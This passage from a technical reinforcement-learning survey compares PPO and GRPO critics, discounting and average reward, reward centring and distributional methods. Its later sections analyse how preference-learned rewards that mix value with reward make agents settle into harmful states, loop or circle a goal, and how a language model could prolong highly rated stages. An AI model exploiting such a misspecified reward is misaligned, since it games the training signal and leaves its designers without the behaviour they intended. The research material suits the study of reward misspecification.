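Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. With 100 attempts per update, the cosines are 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000, they are 0.76 and 0.85. The cosines are equal at about 4,300 attempts. With more attempts than that, GRPO has the higher cosine because PPO's lower noise no longer makes up for its bias, which keeps PPO's cosine below 0.8 at any batch size.

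The researchers tested this account in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The others used two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, with 5, 25 or 200 steps per attempt. There, they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the measured cosines closely, with a median error of 0.003 for the runner and 0.015 for the pendulum. For the runner, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the runner's task grew from 5 steps to 200, which explains why longer tasks favour a critic.

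They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter one on computer-terminal tasks that took up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores in per cent. PPO used length-adaptive GAE, and a smaller α means it relied more on the critic.

| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
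| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

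In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic and, in mathematics, beat the one that relied on it heavily. The pattern was similar in the control tasks, although PPO kept its lead in some of the longer runner tasks.

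These scores roughly quantify Sutskever's "more slowly". At small batch sizes, GRPO needed about four times as many attempts per update to match PPO. In mathematics, GRPO scored 43.3 with 16 attempts and PPO scored 43.0 with four. In the terminal tasks, GRPO scored 38.9 with 2,048 and PPO scored 38.8 with 512. In mathematics, the fourfold difference disappeared once additional attempts no longer improved the result.

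The critic may help mostly as a baseline. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer who mistrusts a critic's later estimates could therefore ignore them and keep most of the benefit, at least in those tasks.

Wei and colleagues also estimated the computation used in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update roughly matched GRPO with 512, and took 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. These figures exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared by all the PPO runs. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO and used 18–29% less computation.

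The terminal results are the most relevant to agents and also the least certain, because each setting had only one training run. The published error margins cover repeated evaluations of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. At each batch size, both versions of PPO were compared with the same GRPO run, so an unlucky GRPO run would make both look better. PPO's critic also received the hidden tests used for grading, and the researchers checked the effect of such information only in mathematics, where it was small.

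Every batch size got the same number of updates, so runs with small batches used less data. GRPO might have caught up by making more small updates instead of larger ones. But SAO's lead appeared only after about 400 steps, and the terminal runs stopped at 200, so longer training could also favour the critic.

### What experiment would settle the rest

A decisive experiment would give each method the same total budget, including critic pretraining, generation and tool use. Researchers would tune the batch size, group size and number of updates separately for each method, then repeat every run with several random seeds. They would test tasks ranging from short mathematics problems to agent tasks lasting hours, and include at least one model much larger than 4 billion parameters.

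The comparison should include GRPO, a running average of past rewards for each prompt, a critic used only as a baseline, a critic whose later estimates also enter the advantages (bootstrapping), and a generative critic. Comparing the running average with the baseline-only critic would show how much it helps to update the forecast as an answer develops. Comparing the two ordinary critics would show whether bootstrapping adds anything. Hou and colleagues found that a running average did much worse than SAO, but SAO's critic was used both as a baseline and for bootstrapping, so their result doesn't separate the two effects.

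Some of the runs should continue until their scores stop improving. If GRPO eventually reached the same level as the critics, Sutskever's claim would hold and the choice would depend only on efficiency. If GRPO levelled off lower at every batch size, a critic would be providing a benefit that more samples cannot.

Researchers should also measure true values by restarting the policy from many points in the same answer, as Shan and colleagues did. This would show whether today's critics miss sharp changes in the chance of success that a better critic could detect.

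## Which summary of future reward to estimate

Before we can compare a critic's estimates with the true values, we have to define value. In the example with states A and B, where the agent always tries, the expected return from A is 2.86 at γ = 0.5, 7.56 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 1, although the agent behaves the same way and collects the same rewards in all three cases. If the task restarts at A after every success and never ends, another natural measure is the average reward per step. The agent makes an attempt every second step and earns 10 on half of its attempts, so the average is 2.5.

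The choice of measure can change what the agent should do. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in twelve steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.85, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.62, so the agent waits.

The better choice also depends on whether rewards count after a run ends. Say the agent can settle for 7 at B. If the run ends with the first reward, trying is better because it is worth 8.40. But if the task restarts forever, settling is better because it earns 3.5 per step, while trying earns 2.5. A failed attempt now uses up two steps in which the agent could have earned another 7.

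Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a similar effect in a simulated humanoid that learned to run. They trained two versions with soft actor-critic. For the first, they counted rewards only until the next fall, and for the second, they also counted rewards after the simulator reset the robot. The second version earned more reward per step (8.0, compared with 6.2), but it needed about 164 resets per 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 for the first, even though each reset carried a penalty of 10.

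### What the discount factor stands for

Economists treat discounting as a real preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this view to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single discount factor mainly by assuming that people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones, and that their choice between two dated rewards depends on the delay between them rather than on the dates themselves.

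Discounting with a single factor γ keeps an agent's choices consistent over time. Postponing two rewards by ten steps multiplies both values by γ^10, so the agent still prefers the same one. Suppose instead that a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at some step and a reward of 1.5 one step later. Ten steps before the smaller reward, the options are worth about 0.09 and 0.125, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Once the smaller reward is available, they are worth 1 and 0.75, so the agent takes the smaller one. People and animals show such reversals, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that a single γ cannot describe them.

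Discounting can also represent the chance that the run will end. If every step carries a 10% chance of ending the run, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.9^t, so the expected total without discounting equals the discounted value at γ = 0.9. The discount factor is then a property of the environment, and it can differ between actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each action its own probability of continuing, so a dangerous action reduces the weight of all later rewards.

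If the agent doesn't know the chance that the run will stop at each step, the weights on future rewards no longer follow a single γ. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) analyses this case. Suppose the chance is either 1% or 20% per step, with equal probability. The weight falls by 10.5% over the first step but by only about 1.3% over the twenty-first, because a run that has lasted twenty steps probably has the lower chance of stopping. An agent that keeps measuring delays from the start of the run doesn't reverse its plans, but its best action may depend on how long the run has lasted.

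Many reinforcement-learning researchers regard γ simply as a setting that makes learning easier. A γ below 1 keeps returns finite, makes the Bellman sweeps converge and reduces noise. If every reward has independent noise with variance 1, an endless return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is 5.3 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. With limited data, a lower γ can therefore produce better decisions even when the designer cares about the distant future. *AdaGamma* (2026) cites work by Amit and colleagues (2020) showing that, for several TD methods, lowering γ acts as regularisation, a restriction that stops a model from fitting noise.

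### The case against discounting in tasks that never end

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) rejects discounted reward as the goal for continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. The usual definition of an optimal policy requires it to have the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists when values are stored in a table, but a neural network may be unable to represent it.

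Suppose a network cannot distinguish two states, so it must take the same action in both. Going left is worth 10 from the first state and 2 from the second, while going right is worth 4 from the first and 7 from the second. Neither policy is better in both states, so a definition that requires the best policy to have the highest value in every state does not identify one. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each state.

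An obvious choice is to weight each state by d(s), the share of time the policy spends there. Averaging the Bellman equation with these weights gives

Σ_s d(s) V(s) = r̄ + γ Σ_s d(s) V(s)

where r̄ is the average reward per step. The same weighted average of V appears on both sides because next states occur with the same frequencies as current states. Solving for it gives r̄/(1 − γ). In the restarting example with γ = 0.9, an agent that always tries has V(A) = 23.68 and V(B) = 26.32, which average 25, or 2.5/0.1. The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so ranking policies this way is the same as ranking them by average reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook makes the same argument for abandoning discounting in continuing tasks with function approximation.

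An ordinary Q-learning agent may still fail to maximise average reward, because it picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and γ affects that choice. Suppose the agent can again take 1 now or 3 in twelve steps, and either choice brings it back to the same decision after thirteen steps. Waiting earns three times as much per step, but a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 1 every time.

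Designers could instead weight states by how often runs start there, which gives discounting a well-defined objective with any network. Naik and colleagues reply that this gives too much weight to the start of an endless run, to which the agent may never return. Their reply is persuasive for a controller that will run for years, but less so if the run really may stop at any step. Their title is therefore too strong, since the problem comes from leaving the weighting of states unspecified. The dispute also matters little for tasks that soon end, such as answering a mathematics problem, because designers can just add up the rewards.

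A sufficiently high γ would also solve the problem in principle. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, and that policies optimal for any γ above it also maximise average reward. But no single γ works for every task, and *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a result that discounting can miss the best policy even with γ arbitrarily close to 1. The γ needed rises with the delay before a reward, and the designer rarely knows the longest delay that matters. For an agent to prefer a reward of 3 later to a reward of 1 now, γ must exceed 0.912 if the delay is twelve steps and 0.9989 if it is a thousand.

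Average reward also has weaknesses. An agent that wastes its first million steps can have the same long-run average as one that does well from the start. If some mistakes are irreversible, the average may also depend on where the agent begins.

### Differential value and reward centring

In the usual continuing task, the average reward is the same from every starting state, so it can't tell the agent which state is better. For that, the agent needs differential values:

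ṽ(s) = E[ (r_t − r̄) + (r_{t+1} − r̄) + ... | s_t = s ]

The differential value of a state is how much more reward the agent will collect from that state than it would by earning the average reward at every step. In the restarting example, the expected rewards from B are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Subtracting the average reward of 2.5 from each gives a running total that alternates between 2.5 and 0. The differential value of B is the average of that running total, 1.25, and the differential value of A is −1.25.

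Differential values satisfy a Bellman equation without a discount factor:

ṽ(s) = E[ r_t − r̄ + ṽ(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s ]

This equation still holds if you add 100 to every value, so it determines only the differences between states. For the same reason, a sweep does not bring every pair of estimates closer together, so the convergence proof for discounted values doesn't apply. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) finds that existing convergence results for average-reward TD all have drawbacks, such as assumptions that exclude value tables. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many statistical questions remain open despite significant recent progress.

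Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use differential values to improve discounted methods. They start from a result by David Blackwell (1962) that splits a discounted value into three parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first part is the same for every state. In the restarting example, it soon dwarfs the rest.

| γ | V(A) | V(B) | r̄/(1 − γ) | V(A) minus the constant | V(B) minus the constant |
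|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23.68 | 26.32 | 25 | −1.32 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 248.74 | 251.26 | 250 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.999 | 2,498.75 | 2,501.25 | 2,500 | −1.25 | 1.25 |

At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.1% in one estimate is as large as the difference between the two states. Reward centring removes most of the constant by subtracting an estimate R̄ of the average reward from every reward. The TD error becomes

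δ_t = r_t − R̄ + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

On-policy, the program can estimate the average reward, R̄, with a running average of the rewards it observes. Off-policy, that running average would estimate the average reward of the policy that generated the data, so the program changes R̄ in proportion to the TD error instead. An error of k in R̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which doesn't change their order.

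Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.999, the learned values had a typical size of 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. The uncentred values at γ = 0.99 imply a correct size of roughly 2,700 at γ = 0.999, so plain Q-learning's values had reached only about half their correct size when training ended. Only plain Q-learning performed worse at high discount factors.

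Wan and colleagues repeated the test on harder problems, using four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Without centring, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task. The drop was sometimes less than 1%, but it was 42–75% for the humanoid with automatic resets. Adding 100 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations.

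Centring raised average performance by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for soft actor-critic and 9% for PPO. The soft actor-critic gain comes almost entirely from one swimming task, and the average gain over the other 14 tasks is 7%. Centring also made the algorithms insensitive to constants added to the rewards. Performance still fell at high γ, though much less sharply, so the large constant is only part of the difficulty. A longer horizon also brings more noise and slower learning.

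Centring rewards by subtracting their average can ruin a task that ends. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centring makes every reward zero, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

### When the designer wants the total reward

In tasks that end, designers often judge an agent by its total reward but train it with discounting. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The agent can stay at the start, with a penalty of 1 per step forever, or take five steps to the goal, with penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties total 10 for staying and 11.4 for going, so the agent never leaves. With a factor of 0.95, they total 20 and 13.1, so it goes to the goal.

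*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much total reward an agent can lose by training on discounted values. Two of the bound's three terms disappear as the Bellman error goes to zero. The third is proportional to L(1 − γ)M, where L is the maximum length of a run and M is the largest value the network can output. More accurate training can't remove this term because it comes from optimising discounted reward instead of total reward.

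They also claim that raising γ can fail completely when an agent can loop. In their example, a two-step loop gives a reward of −1 and then +γ, and the agent can leave at the second step by taking a reward of −1 instead of +γ. Staying forever has a discounted return of −1, because each positive reward cancels the next negative one. Leaving at the first chance has a discounted return of −1 − γ. An agent that maximizes discounted return therefore stays, although its undiscounted total falls without limit.

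This happens for every γ below 1 only because the example changes the reward together with γ. If the positive reward stays at 0.9, the agent remains in the loop at γ = 0.95 and leaves at γ = 0.98. The example therefore shows only that no γ is safe for all reward functions.

Yin and colleagues change the rewards in recorded runs so that runs with higher totals also have higher discounted returns. On two simulated walking robots, with runs of up to 8,000 steps, their method at γ = 0.99 ended training with better results than the unmodified algorithms at either 0.99 or 0.999. Each result comes from five training runs. The method ranks individual runs correctly, but it may still rank policies incorrectly in a random environment, because the policy with the highest average rescaled return may not have the highest average original total. An earlier proposal, *Reward Tweaking* (2020), instead learns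 a new reward function for which the policy with the highest discounted return also maximises the original total.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Every measure so far averages over possible futures. Two actions can have the same mean return but very different risks. Distributional reinforcement learning captures this difference by estimating the probability of each possible return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos with arguing in 2017 that the distribution is fundamental to reinforcement learning, not just a tool for avoiding risk.

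Let Z(s,a) be the random return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Z(s,a) has the same distribution as r_t + γ Z(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

In the original example, where the run ends with the first success, the return from trying at B is 10 half the time and otherwise 0.81 times a fresh draw from the same distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

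A common method stores probabilities for a fixed grid of returns. To build a training target, the program takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. It then splits the probability of each result between the two nearest grid points. On a grid of whole numbers, it assigns 90% of the probability of a return of 8.1 to 8 and 10% to 9, which preserves the mean. A classification loss is used to train the network to match this target.

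For a fixed policy, repeated exact updates converge, as they do for ordinary values. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the proof in terms of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Multiplying returns by γ shrinks these distances.

### Risk, and plans the agent will not keep

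An agent can account for risk by maximising the average of its worst 5% of returns, a measure called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. If it tries at B with γ = 0.9, the worst 5% of returns average 3.45 and come from runs with at least four failures. An agent that maximises this measure therefore settles for 7, even though trying has the higher mean.

This risk depends on the discounting. At γ = 1, every run that keeps trying returns 10, so the worst 5% of runs also average 10 and the same cautious agent tries. *Decoupling Time and Risk* argues that researchers have mostly studied preferences about time and risk separately, although designers need to specify both.

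A risk-averse agent can also make plans that it later abandons. Suppose an agent maximizes the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. Half of its runs bring 20 and end. In the other half, it reaches a state where it can take a certain 4 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 95% and nothing otherwise. Seen from the start, the gamble pays nothing in only 2.5% of runs, so the worst 5% of runs include equal shares of 0 and 10. Their average is 5, which is better than 4, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice, the worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes are all zero, so it takes the 4.

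The mean has no such problem, because the best plan from the start is also the best plan from every state it leads to, which lets the Bellman equation work backwards one step at a time. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) notes that the shortfall measure does not fit the standard model because it lacks this property.

The agent can avoid the reversal by fixing a target return at the start and minimising how far it misses that target on average. In the example, the right target is 10. The certain 4 misses it by 6, while the gamble misses it by 0.5 on average, so the agent keeps to its plan. In longer tasks, the agent must also remember how much reward it has collected, which makes the state larger.

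### When distributions help

*Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with linear functions, estimating the full distribution of future reward for a fixed policy is statistically no harder than estimating its mean, so it need not take more data. The proof does not cover neural networks that learn their own features.

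Distributional critics have the clearest benefit when the goal involves risk. *Value Flows* (2025) tests several methods on a chain of states that ends in a highly variable reward. Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best mean return but could not learn the cautious policy, which does best on the worst 10% of returns. Two distributional methods, Value Flows and IQN, found the cautious policy in about 600 training steps. C51, a distributional method that uses a fixed grid of possible returns, had not found it after 5,000. A distributional critic therefore does not guarantee good decisions about risk, because these depend on how accurately it estimates rare outcomes.

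Many systems, including $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ and the robot critic in *Value as Memory* (2026), learn a distribution over future reward but use only its mean. Any benefit they get from learning the distribution comes from easier training, not from information about risk.

When a language model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of success determines the whole distribution of future reward. Predicting the distribution could help when rewards are graded or noisy. *DVPO* (2025) addresses noisy rewards by predicting a distribution for each token, then narrowing its lower tail and widening its upper one.

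A narrow predicted distribution means that the critic predicts little variation in returns, not that the critic is reliable. That prediction may be wrong for an action missing from the training data.

### States the agent cannot tell apart

When the agent cannot see everything that matters, the value it estimates is an average over possible present states as well as possible futures. In the earlier variant, the exit at B works less often after a failed attempt, and the agent can't tell whether one has occurred. B's average value there was 6.77, because a third of arrivals were first arrivals, worth 7.58, and the rest were worth 6.37.

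This average depends on how often each hidden state occurs. If half the runs began with the exit already jammed, the exit would be working normally on only one arrival in seven, and the average would fall to 6.54. The agent would still see and do the same things at B, and each hidden state would still have the same value.

*Commit to the Bit* (2026) therefore defines the error of a value estimate using the long-run frequencies of the hidden states. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then the average value given what the agent observes. The paper also proposes the Bellman risk, a version of the Bellman error that depends only on observable data. This avoids the difficulty in Sutton and Barto's example, where two environments that produce identical data have different Bellman errors.

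The frequencies also depend on the policy, which can stop policy iteration from converging. Suppose the agent can again take 7 at B. If it always tries, trying is worth 6.77 on average, so it switches to taking the 7. Every arrival is then a first arrival, and trying once and taking the 7 if that fails is worth 7.84, as in the original example, so the agent switches back to trying. It alternates between the two policies forever, although each switch looks like an improvement under the current values. An agent that remembers whether it has already failed can do better than either policy by trying once and then taking the 7, which is worth 7.84 on a first arrival.

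## When value is mistaken for reward

All these measures of future reward assume the rewards are known. For many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, nobody can write a suitable reward function, so designers learn one from people's choices. People compare two short recordings of behaviour, called clips, and pick the one they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains their choices. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models.

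People's choices also depend on what they expect to happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who cares only about winning at chess. This person often prefers clips in which the opponent loses a queen, because the capture makes a win more likely. The capture raises the value of the position but brings no reward. A program that treats the choice as evidence about reward will assign reward to capturing queens, as if it were a goal in itself.

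### Two models of a choice

To learn from choices, the program needs a model of how they depend on rewards. In the standard model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, each clip's score is the sum of its rewards. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The program adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the observed choices as well as possible.

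Marklund and Van Roy add the value of the clip's last state:

score = r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

This is the undiscounted n-step return from TD learning, except that V is the person's own estimate of future reward. If people choose by this score but the program models them as using the standard one, it has to treat their expectations as rewards.

### An example with three states

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm this can do. In their example, the agent can move or stay, and the reward depends only on its current state:

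- The common state has reward 0. Moving takes the agent to the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- The middle state has reward −1. Moving always takes the agent to the goal, and staying keeps it in the middle.
- The goal has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle and one at the goal. Each cycle of 102 steps yields a total reward of 19, or 0.186 per step. The worst policy is to move to the middle state and stay there, which gives −1 per step.

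Suppose the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that is correct except in the middle state, where it is 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the middle state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The agent that maximises the proxy reward therefore follows the worst policy. The goal is worth twenty times as much as the middle state, but the agent can reach it only once every 102 steps on average, while it can collect the middle state's proxy reward at every step. Staying in the middle state looks best whenever its proxy reward is above 0.198.

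### How little value is enough

To measure the confusion, Marklund and colleagues write the proxy as a mixture of the true reward and the value:

proxy = (1 − β) r + β V

Here β is the degree of conflation, and rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it makes no difference. V is the differential value under the best policy, so only differences between states matter. If we set the common state's value to 0, the middle state's value is 18.63 and the goal's is 19.81. These two values are close because the goal is only one step from the middle state.

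With these numbers, the agent stays in the middle state once β exceeds about 0.061. A proxy that is 94% reward and 6% value still produces the right policy, but one that is 93% reward and 7% value produces the worst one. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit.

The paper's first theorem generalises this result. If β stays above a fixed positive minimum, M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove this for ε below a third of the minimum β and M above 9 divided by the square of that minimum. These bounds are conservative, since for β = 0.07 they require M to exceed 1,800, but the example already fails at M = 20.

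### How people's choices produce the proxy

The second theorem gives conditions under which a proxy reward learned from people's choices equals the value function plus a constant. People choose between clips by the score that includes the last state's value, but the program fits the standard model to an unlimited number of their choices. The learned reward depends only on the state. Each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others.

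The proof is short. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two last states. The program can explain this choice only by a difference in reward between those states, so it learns the difference in value as a difference in reward. (The proof counts the last state's reward in the standard score. The paper's formula for that score leaves it out, which would make the two scores equal.)

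For example, suppose one clip remains in the common state and the other reaches the middle state. Someone who considers only the rewards of the last states, 0 and −1, chooses the first clip 73% of the time. Someone who considers value almost always chooses the second, because the middle state has a value 18.63 higher. The program then gives the middle state a reward 18.63 higher than the common state's.

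The third theorem applies this result to the three-state example. If people judge values correctly and the second theorem's conditions hold, then for every ε between 0 and 1, the trained agent earns −1 per step whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough. The agent can therefore fail even when people are right about the future.

A longer clip contains more rewards but still only one final value, so the learned function becomes a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues claim that severe misalignment follows in this case too, but their theorems do not cover learning from longer clips.

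### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the environment. States with high reward are hard to visit often, and the agent can frequently visit other states that have high value but a true reward well below average.

Changing the example shows why both properties matter. If ε were 1, the agent could reach the goal every third step. Always moving would then bring an average proxy reward of 7, so the agent would no longer stay in the middle state for a proxy reward of 1. If ε stayed small but the agent had to leave the middle state after one step, it could not keep collecting the proxy reward there. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these properties, but leave a general theorem to future work.

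### Rewarding progress safely

Designers often reward intermediate progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly when the only reward comes at the end. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do it without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this amount to each reward:

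γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... = −Φ(s_0)

The potentials after the first cancel, as the later estimates do in a sum of TD errors. If the run ends, this requires its final state to have a potential of zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's value from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

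This shows where the three-state example goes wrong. Let Φ be 2 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere, and let γ = 1, since the example uses average reward. Adding Φ itself to the reward changes the middle state's reward from −1 to 1, which is the harmful proxy in the table. Adding the difference in Φ instead gives the agent an extra 2 when it enters the middle state, nothing extra while it stays there, and −2 when it leaves. Staying in the middle state then still averages −1 per step in the long run, and a full cycle still brings 19.

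The same is true if Φ is the correct value function. Value is safe as a potential because the agent gains only when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it moves back. When designers use value as a reward, the agent collects it at every step, even if it makes no further progress.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environment, though not necessarily in every one, as the case with ε = 1 shows. They traced several known failures of shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential. In one case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal forever. If the reward had come from a potential, the agent would have lost as much by riding away as it had gained by riding closer.

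Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at the potential. Expectations about the future therefore belong in the initial value estimates, where experience can correct them, and not in the reward, which experience cannot correct because it is the agent's only standard for judging outcomes.

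Designers do not always use the safe form. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping without this guarantee. *World Potential Model* (2026) gives an example of a training signal that favours early progress. The signal adds to the return a weighted average of the potentials along a run, with weights that depend on a constant ρ. If ρ = 0.9, a run with potentials 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, while one with potentials 0, 0 and 1 scores 0.81. Under the rule of Ng and colleagues at γ = 1, the two runs would get the same total if they started from the same state.

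The designer may want to favor early progress. But under the same formula, a run that stays at 0.9 throughout scores 0.9, which is more than the run that reaches 1 only at the end. A large enough environment reward for finishing would reverse this order.

### When choices reveal advantage

People may also judge a clip by the quality of its decisions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) score a clip by the sum of its advantages under the best policy. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The advantages add up to 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second, so the advantage model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first. When Knox and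 colleagues collected people's choices in a grid world, the advantage model predicted them better than the standard model did.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people choose by advantage but the program assumes the standard model. The program then learns an estimate of the advantage function and treats it as a reward. If the estimate is exact, this does not harm the final policy. In each state, the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent gets the highest possible total, zero, only by always choosing a best action.

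This result follows from potential-based shaping, because using the optimal value function as the potential turns the reward into the advantage. In the three-state example, staying in the middle state has an advantage of −1.19, so an agent trained on advantages would lose 1.19 at every step it stayed, while one trained on values would gain.

In an environment without randomness, the same choices between clips can fit either interpretation. For clips that start in the same state, the advantage score differs from Marklund and Van Roy's score only by the starting state's value, which cancels when the clips are compared. Under the second theorem's conditions, a learned reward that depends only on the state must then equal the value function up to a constant. A reward that also depends on the action can equal the advantage, but comparisons of single steps from the same state determine it only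 up to a separate constant for each state. Whether the agent learns to wait in valuable states can therefore depend on the form of the learned reward and on which clips people compare.

### When the confusion does little harm

A learned advantage function always contains some error. Adding the same constant to the score of every step doesn't change any preference between clips of equal length, so the program can't learn that constant from choices between such clips. The constant matters in tasks that can end. Suppose each step of a pointless loop has an advantage of −0.1, and the program's estimates are all 0.2 too high. The agent then gains 0.1 per step by circling forever. If the estimates are too low, it may end the task too early.

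Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards and maximised their sum with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the task. Extending the clips past the end of the task with zero-reward steps brought the highest score in each state closer to zero and reduced the problem.

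The confusion also does little harm when the agent does not add up scores over time. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chat models usually treat each reply as a separate decision with a single score, so the model cannot collect that score again by waiting in a promising state. Including the reply's expected consequences in the score even helps, because the model should take them into account. But if developers add up such scores over the turns of a long task, the model could again gain by prolonging a stage that people rate highly.

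### Separating reward from value

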